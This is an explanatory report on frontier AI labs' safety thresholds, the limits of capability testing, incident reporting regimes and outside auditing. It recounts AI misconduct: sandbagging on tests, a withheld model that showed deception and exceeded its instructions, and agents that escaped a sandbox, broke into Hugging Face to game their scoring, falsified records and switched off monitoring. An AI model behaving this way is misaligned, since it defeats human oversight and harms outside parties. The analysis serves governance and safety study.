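Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The fear is that new models could advance faster than people's ability to test and control them. Anthropic's thresholds are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's are in its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
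| Anthropic | 3.1 (2026) | AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve |
| OpenAI, High | April 2025 | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, Critical | April 2025 | AI research is fully automated, or a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | September 2025 | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
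| Google DeepMind, automation | September 2025 | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

If AI had doubled the pace of progress at all three companies, Anthropic would have reached its threshold. Google DeepMind would probably have reached its acceleration threshold, depending on what "substantially" means. OpenAI would be far from the fivefold speed-up in its Critical level, and whether it had reached High would depend on how much a good assistant contributes. Outsiders therefore can't compare the companies by counting the thresholds each has crossed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had seven experts grade the frameworks in 2026. The institute recommended that all three companies make their thresholds more measurable.

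A threshold with a number in it can still be ambiguous. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take this to mean that capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the pace of progress, because they may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the pace of progress.

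Each company can rewrite its own thresholds. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the board approved changes that the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement. No outsider has a final vote on these thresholds like the one drug regulators have on ICH's testing guidelines.

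### How the promises changed

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the company had put the stronger safeguards in place. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety requirements. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

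Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more revealing reason, which was that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. But Boeing faced a similar temptation when it rated the danger of MCAS. The more a company stands to lose by crossing a threshold, the less outsiders should rely on that company to judge whether it has.

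According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and some companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do. This is the free-riding problem again, because a pause makes everyone safer but disadvantages only the company that pauses.

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' policies, and describes three disputes over whether a company had followed its own rules:

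- In August 2025 xAI undertook not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model for coding.
- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyberattacks, without all the safeguards that critics thought the rating required. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that the missing safeguards were only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
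- The same month, Google upgraded a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a test where the company's earlier model had scored 31.1%. Google's framework promises new evaluations after a material improvement. The company first pointed to its tests of the earlier model, then told the Midas Project that it had run additional ones.

Gallagher is a critic, and some of the companies' replies are reasonable. But in each case the company under suspicion decided what its own rule meant. In the British drug industry, by contrast, a panel rules on complaints of misleading advertising and publishes its reasons.

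### What California and Europe require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law doesn't set thresholds, so each company still chooses its own.

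The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, and state what safeguards each tier needs. They give this framework to the EU's AI Office and send the office a report on each model before putting the model on the European market. A regulator therefore sees more than the public does, although the companies still write the tiers.

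To comply with SB 53, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher reports that it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, and that the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. An audit confirming that Anthropic had followed the framework would therefore provide little assurance about its safeguards.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has defended SB 53's open-endedness, arguing that AI changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. That is a strong argument against putting thresholds into a statute but a weaker one for letting each company write its own, since USP's experts revise drug standards without either Congress or a manufacturer choosing the text.

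### How little a clean test result proves

Suppose a company asks a model to carry out a practice cyberattack 30 times, and it fails every time. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

The right-hand column of the table shows what that rate would mean if a criminal could try 100 times.

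| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still open | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The true success rate may be zero in every row, but after 30 failed attempts, the company can't rule out that the model would almost certainly succeed for a persistent attacker. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks. If the company makes 300 attempts at the same ten tasks, it learns little about how the model would do on other tasks.

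Results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model may do much better with good tools, careful instructions and more time. If a skilled attacker can get five times the success rate that the company's testers got, a model that tests at the 1% limit would let that attacker succeed 5% of the time.

An AI model might recognise a capability test and perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating the test doesn't solve this, because the model can deliberately fail every attempt. A genuine success, however, proves that the model can do the task, so capability tests are better at showing that a model has crossed a threshold than at showing that it hasn't.

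### Had Anthropic crossed its own line?

A company has to measure its own pace of progress to test whether AI is accelerating its research. In 2026, an outside evaluator repeatedly found fault with how Anthropic had measured its pace.

In February Anthropic published a risk report which concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It found the report's own evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also relied heavily on internal evidence that the public could not see, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

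In its August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. Using one of the private report's indicators, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording was accurate for that figure, but would have been equally accurate for 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

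METR published this review on 5 November alongside a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident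 that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Acting on expectations can be reasonable, because a warning is most useful before the danger arrives, but outsiders can't check a company's expectations. Anthropic's explanation also didn't make clear whether the August report had been wrong. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

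METR's figures don't settle whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. If progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is less than double. But version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy used 2018–2024 as its baseline, while METR's began in March 2024. If progress had already sped up by then, the increase since 2018–2024 would be larger than METR's figure.

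The choice of method matters even more. Across other reasonable ways of analysing the data, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models had raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so people who could see only the released models would have found less acceleration. The threshold is 2, so whoever chooses the method can often determine whether the estimate crosses it. For the same reason, drug companies have to name a trial's primary outcome before enrolling the first patient. Anthropic could commit in advance to an index, a baseline, a set of models and a method of analysis.

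Readers also have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even so, METR's involvement helped, because the public learned that Anthropic's August statement had given an incomplete picture, and learned it from someone who had seen the private version.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

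Giving up a launch is better evidence of sincerity than publishing a policy. But OpenAI gave up the launch because of the model's behaviour, not because the model reached a published capability threshold. Outsiders don't know what score OpenAI required, how far the model fell short or how much better GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, did on the same tests. Anthropic's threshold is public, but version 3.0 of its policy had already removed the promise to pause that once gave such thresholds their force.

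### Two attempts at a common scale

If every company uses its own measures, outsiders can't compare them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a shared scale for jailbreaks, which are repeatable ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four scores, which assessors combine into an overall rating:

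- Capability gain is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do.
- Capability scope is how wide a range of abilities it unlocks.
- Ease of deployment is how easily someone can use it.
- Ease of discovery is how easily someone can find it.

A sentence that anyone can paste into a chatbot to get working attack code should therefore rate far above a trick that takes an expert a week and produces textbook material. Like API's tiers for refinery leaks, the scheme could give companies a common vocabulary and help them fix the worst problems first. This is only a first version, and the forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. Outsiders should wait for those results before relying on a rating. The forum is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026 but will decide what to change in consultation with its members. It did not commit to publishing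 the ratings in its announcement.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more ambitious scale in November. It uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before it is trained to be a useful assistant. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure of the next word fragment as someone guessing between two equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

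Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures helped its competitors, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Loss avoids some weaknesses of ordinary capability tests. A company can score a model on a huge number of predictions, so chance has little effect on the score, and the result doesn't depend on how well someone writes the instructions.

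Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss alone would treat them the same. It could also push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

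In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, particularly if a cap made companies put all their effort into other methods. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that "We must establish a stopping point," but on these figures a cap on perplexity alone would only slow companies down. The proposal allows other measurements, so this is a reason to add some rather than abandon limits.

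The scores aren't yet comparable either, because each company tests its models on its own private code. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model could both have a loss of 0.80 and still differ considerably in ability, and a company could improve its score by choosing easier text. An outside body could solve much of this problem by scoring every company's models on the same secret text.

### What drug and aircraft approval would demand

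AI developers only partly meet the conditions that regulators set for drug companies: tests fixed in advance, complete results held by a regulator, and data on actual harm. Developers publish their thresholds beforehand, but they can change the tests, the analysis or the thresholds after seeing early results. METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's data, but no outside body holds every developer's complete results the way the FDA holds trial results for the drugs it reviews. Developers also have data on capabilities but hardly any on the catastrophes that the thresholds are supposed to prevent.

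Developers have to act on predictions, because the first accident on record could be the worst one, such as a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help. They can therefore object that this last condition is impossible to meet. But regulators also approve drugs and aircraft before either has a record in public use, so the lack of accidents doesn't excuse a developer from producing strong evidence in advance.

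Aircraft engineers face a similar problem. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing that an airliner meets this standard with test flights alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, by the same arithmetic as in the practice cyberattacks. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, they should both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Such calculations can go badly wrong when an assumption is false, as Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions was, but other engineers can check them.

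Nobody can yet do this for an AI model. Its parts have no known failure rates, and a second model that monitors the first may share its faults, so multiplying the two models' failure rates could be very misleading. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as a goal the kind of structured safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI. Drug regulators also have evidence from trials on a few thousand volunteers, but AI developers cannot run a small trial of a catastrophe.

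The comparison therefore suggests that outsiders can hold developers to a standard before accidents happen, though it doesn't show that developers could prove their models safe to the standard expected of airliners. A developer could now commit to its tests and methods in advance and give a regulator all the results, though it would lose some confidentiality and flexibility. If its evidence is weaker than an aircraft manufacturer's, it has more reason to do so.

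Developers also have some outcome data already. Models have deceived users, exceeded their instructions and broken out of test environments, and people have found ways around their safeguards. These are the industry's near misses, and outsiders can learn from them only if the companies that first see them report what happened.

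## Sharing and reporting AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody had told these agents to attack another company. The break-in injured no one and did limited financial damage, so for the industry as a whole it was closer to a near miss than to a crash.

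Frontier developers have three main channels for sharing or reporting AI incidents: a private agreement among rivals, public collections of incidents, and legally required reports. The table uses California's SB 53 as the example of a legal requirement.

| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | AI Incident Database | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Six member companies, voluntarily | Anyone | Frontier developers must, and the public may |
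| What | Flaws, threats and dangerous abilities | Harm that AI has done in the world | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" |
| To whom | The other members | A non-profit's editors | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Protection | Confidentiality and limits on use | None from lawsuits | Confidential submission |
| Who can read it | Members | Everyone | State officials |

### What six rivals tell one another

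Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Forum's agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three categories of information that they may share:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak.
- Threats are attempts to steal or tamper with a model, including who might be behind them.
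- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits companies to nine uses of a rival's information, all of which concern safety or security. If Microsoft passes on a jailbreak, for example, Anthropic may test its own models against it and train them to resist it, but may not use the information to build a better product. The Forum's lawyers had to make sure the exchange didn't break antitrust law, since the members compete.

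The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the material to write guidance on prompts that could serve legitimate or dangerous purposes. In May, it said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. Neither document gives the number of items shared, the number of companies that contributed or the changes that companies made. By contrast, the aviation reporting system, ASRS, had counts of both its alerts and the responses to them after three months.

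The three categories also describe flaws and abilities more than events. A model's escape from a test could count as evidence of autonomy, but each company decides whether to mention it. Some developers are outside the agreement. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI shared such information with its rivals. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

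### A public list that companies don't fill

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, modeling it on aviation's accident records. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit or search incidents, which range from deepfake fraud to a chatbot's alleged part in a teenager's suicide.

McGregor expected companies and governments to contribute records, but eight years later this has mostly not happened. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) calls this an impasse and blames liability. A person suing a company has to show that it caused harm, and an engineer's honest account of what went wrong would help prove this. The companies that understand a failure best therefore have the most reason not to write it down. Governments also hold back, because collecting evidence against powerful companies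 is politically harder than collecting reports of software flaws, which nearly everyone wants fixed.

McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, and advises governments to begin with security incidents. Companies that followed this advice might make safer products, but they would give outsiders nothing to read.

Without company records, public collections include only the incidents that become known in other ways. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that incidents in a similar database run by the OECD rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. As with pilots' reports, the rise could reflect more failures, more use of AI or more attention from journalists, so readers can use a public collection to confirm that a kind of failure happens but not to measure how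 often.

### What the law counts as an incident

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The harm required ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

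The fourth kind needs no injury. An event qualifies only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and thereby showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, so an event that doesn't meet it is not covered in any of the three states.

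The reports can be very short, since the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the confidential portal, where large developers must also send, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The page gives no count of the reports received. Cal OES must report to the governor and the Legislature, but leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

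The EU's Code of Practice requires much more detail from the companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. The report must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the root cause. Companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. They must also watch for incidents in the news and let users and third parties report them. The companies send their reports to the authorities, not the public.

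Congress has not yet created a federal duty to report AI incidents. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and start with voluntary reporting, according to McGregor.

### Who knew about the break-in, and when

OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed chronology. The table combines it with Hugging Face's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
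|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents in training were leaving one another messages and had reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 27 June | An alert led to similar activity during a cybersecurity test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert showed that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI's incident responders, who shut the service down |
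| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the attack itself |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the attack to its own test | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its part | The public |

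OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signs could have led it to act sooner, and that its incident-response leaders didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. Someone at the company had seen such messages about six weeks earlier. Much as at the FAA before the Washington collision, the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

OpenAI did use one channel well. On 6 July it told the software service's developer about the flaw that the agents had exploited, as security researchers routinely do. But the warning covered only the developer's product, not OpenAI's trouble containing its agents. Two days later, the agents broke out through a different flaw.

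### Why the reporting laws did not apply

A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died, and Arnold and Llerena had already doubted whether the deception category fitted, because it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or just used every means available. The break-in's link to a future catastrophe was even weaker.

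KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. They think this part of the definition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether agents would attack a real company.

Their larger criticism is that a company can't know whether a model deceived it, or what the episode implies about catastrophic risk, until someone has investigated. Yet the law requires a report only if the company already has those answers, which the report is supposed to produce.

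Even a broader definition, covering any unauthorised escape, would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised what it was seeing. If a 15-day reporting period had started on 26 May, California would have heard by 10 June, a month before the attack. If it had started with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. If it had started when OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, the state could have learned of the attack two weeks after the public did.

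OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which didn't trigger the law either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

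### What the invited investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, the evaluator that had examined Anthropic's pace of research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 full records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

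They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI first said the agents had gone looking for the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better would not remove that motive.

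However, OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also did not cover the company's response or its plans for fixing the problem. So the investigators could explain what the agents did, but not why OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment, but it accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. More unusually, the investigators disclose that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions,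 though they stand by their findings. Investigators who depend on companies for future access have a reason to soften their criticism, as do auditors who depend on clients for future contracts.

### What the lawsuits have added

State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI in early August asking it to preserve its records. On 16 November, California sued the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which mentions AI incidents.

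The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. None of the three channels had produced a comparable figure. The figure is only an allegation, and "losing control" could cover anything from a blocked web request to another incident like the Hugging Face one. Still, it suggests that the public had heard about only a small share of the cases.

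The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control in July from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's report describes an internal alert on 19 July, followed by a discovery that Hugging Face helped to confirm. A court could settle this by examining the records, which METR had agreed not to do.

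*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. The spokesperson also pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards.

California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state also demands that the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, which could cost far more.

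### Measured against aviation

NASA could collect pilots' reports of their own mistakes because it had no power to punish them. The Forum can't fine anyone either, but it passes information to the reporting company's competitors. California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't compete with the companies that report to it, and the attorney general, not the office, brought the lawsuit. Still, a confidential portal mainly keeps a report from the public. The FAA's rule protects pilots better because it stops the regulator from using their reports as evidence.

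The Forum's agreement protects companies' secrets but not their employees. An engineer who let a test continue after an alert is in much the same position as a pilot who misread a chart, but has no similar promise of leniency. SB 53 forbids retaliation against some employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but that helps whistleblowers more than people who admit mistakes. Lawsuits can also discourage reporting. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that Alabama's attorney general demanded the names of staff who had raised safety concerns. Investigators may want to know whose warnings the company ignored, but employees elsewhere may conclude that a warning could put them in a government file, a risk ASRS tries to avoid by removing names.

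No reporting scheme reliably covers near misses. The state laws mostly leave them out, and the Forum argues that voluntary sharing suits them better. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has proposed a federal database with compulsory reports of the most serious events and voluntary reports of near misses, similar to the split in aviation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that sweeping requirements would burden companies and produce little useful information. He would rather focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. But a scheme limited to critical incidents would probably have missed the events of May and June, which were neither catastrophic nor trivial.

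Those who report incidents also need to see results. The Forum could publish how many warnings members sent, how many led to a change and how many companies sent none, much as ASRS publishes totals for its alerts. These totals would not reveal any jailbreaks.

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, which investigates crashes whether or not the airline agrees. After the Hugging Face break-in, the public had to rely first on outsiders whom the company invited and who worked within limits it set, and then on a state prosecutor whom the company had reason to resist.

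### Does fear of penalties justify secrecy?

The Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It says companies would "rationally limit what they share" if telling other members about a problem could require them to tell the government too. Aviation history supports this, since pilots' organisations opposed the FAA's own reporting programme but backed NASA's. McGregor, who runs a public database and has no obvious interest in protecting companies, reaches much the same conclusion.

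California sued OpenAI even though the company had published more than the law required, and rivals could decide that saying nothing is safer. But OpenAI could hardly have kept the July attack quiet, because Hugging Face had already announced it and had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. The events of May are a better test of OpenAI's candour, and the company described them publicly only after the July attack had drawn attention. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

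Closed sharing would not have told outsiders about any of this. An insurer can't learn from the Forum whether a company has had one escape or 80, and a regulator can't tell whether members share their worst failures or only the harmless ones. The chemical industry's members-only database has the same weakness, but chemical companies must also report serious accidents to public bodies.

A law modelled on aviation's ban on using reports as evidence could preserve most of the candour. It could bar regulators from using what a company tells the Forum, while requiring the company to report the underlying event to the state whether or not it had told the Forum. Sharing with the Forum would then add nothing to the company's legal risk.

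Companies would still fear the compulsory report itself. Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing the burden by requiring only a short notice at first, and a fuller account once the company has contained the problem. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society argues that reporting can help a company in court, as evidence that it acted responsibly. That may be true of a company that fixed what it reported, but the record would hurt one that saw a warning and carried on. Jeanmarie's argument is therefore unlikely to reassure the companies whose reports matter most.

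### Where AI differs

Removing names hides the source of a report less well when there are so few companies. An anonymous ASRS report could come from any of thousands of pilots. If one of the Forum's six members files an anonymous report, each of the others knows it came from one of five rivals, and a detail such as the number of agents may reveal which one. Legal protection is therefore more important in AI than in aviation.

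Some details are also dangerous to publish. Unlike a pilot's account of a confusing chart, which helps other pilots, a precise account of a jailbreak helps anyone who wants to use it. This is a good reason to delay publication, but not to keep the details secret permanently. Security researchers commonly report a flaw to the product's maker and publish after it has been fixed. OpenAI published a long account of the break-in within weeks. Outsiders most need the dates, the number of escapes and the time each one took to detect, which give an attacker little help.

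The hardest difference from aviation is that an AI company may not know it has had an incident. A plane crash is obvious, but when Hugging Face's staff stopped an attack by OpenAI's agents, OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to them. Aviation investigators can also usually trust the flight recorder, whereas an AI system under investigation may have altered the evidence. Wijk and colleagues examined agents' records and found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though only on a small scale. Boone reports that OpenAI later discovered agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

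A company's incident count therefore depends heavily on how well it monitors for incidents. If OpenAI's monitoring caught 80% of its losses of control, 80 known cases would imply about 100 in total. If it caught 20%, the same 80 cases would imply about 400. A rival that reported five cases might have safer models or weaker monitoring.

Victims can fill part of the gap, because they may notice an attack that the developer missed. California's portal already accepts reports from the public, and the EU's code requires signatories to give third parties a way to report. But most of the 80-plus alleged cases may never have involved another company's systems. To find those, an outsider has to be able to examine the developer's records and test its monitoring.

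## Outside auditors and the proposed AI standards body

In autumn 2026, two plans took shape to have outsiders examine records and test safeguards inside AI companies. Six companies promised the White House that they would hire safety auditors by the end of the year. Three of the six, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also planning their own standards body, whose standards would cover auditor certification.

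### How the standards body lost its regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need first-rate engineers and a lot of computing power. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers.

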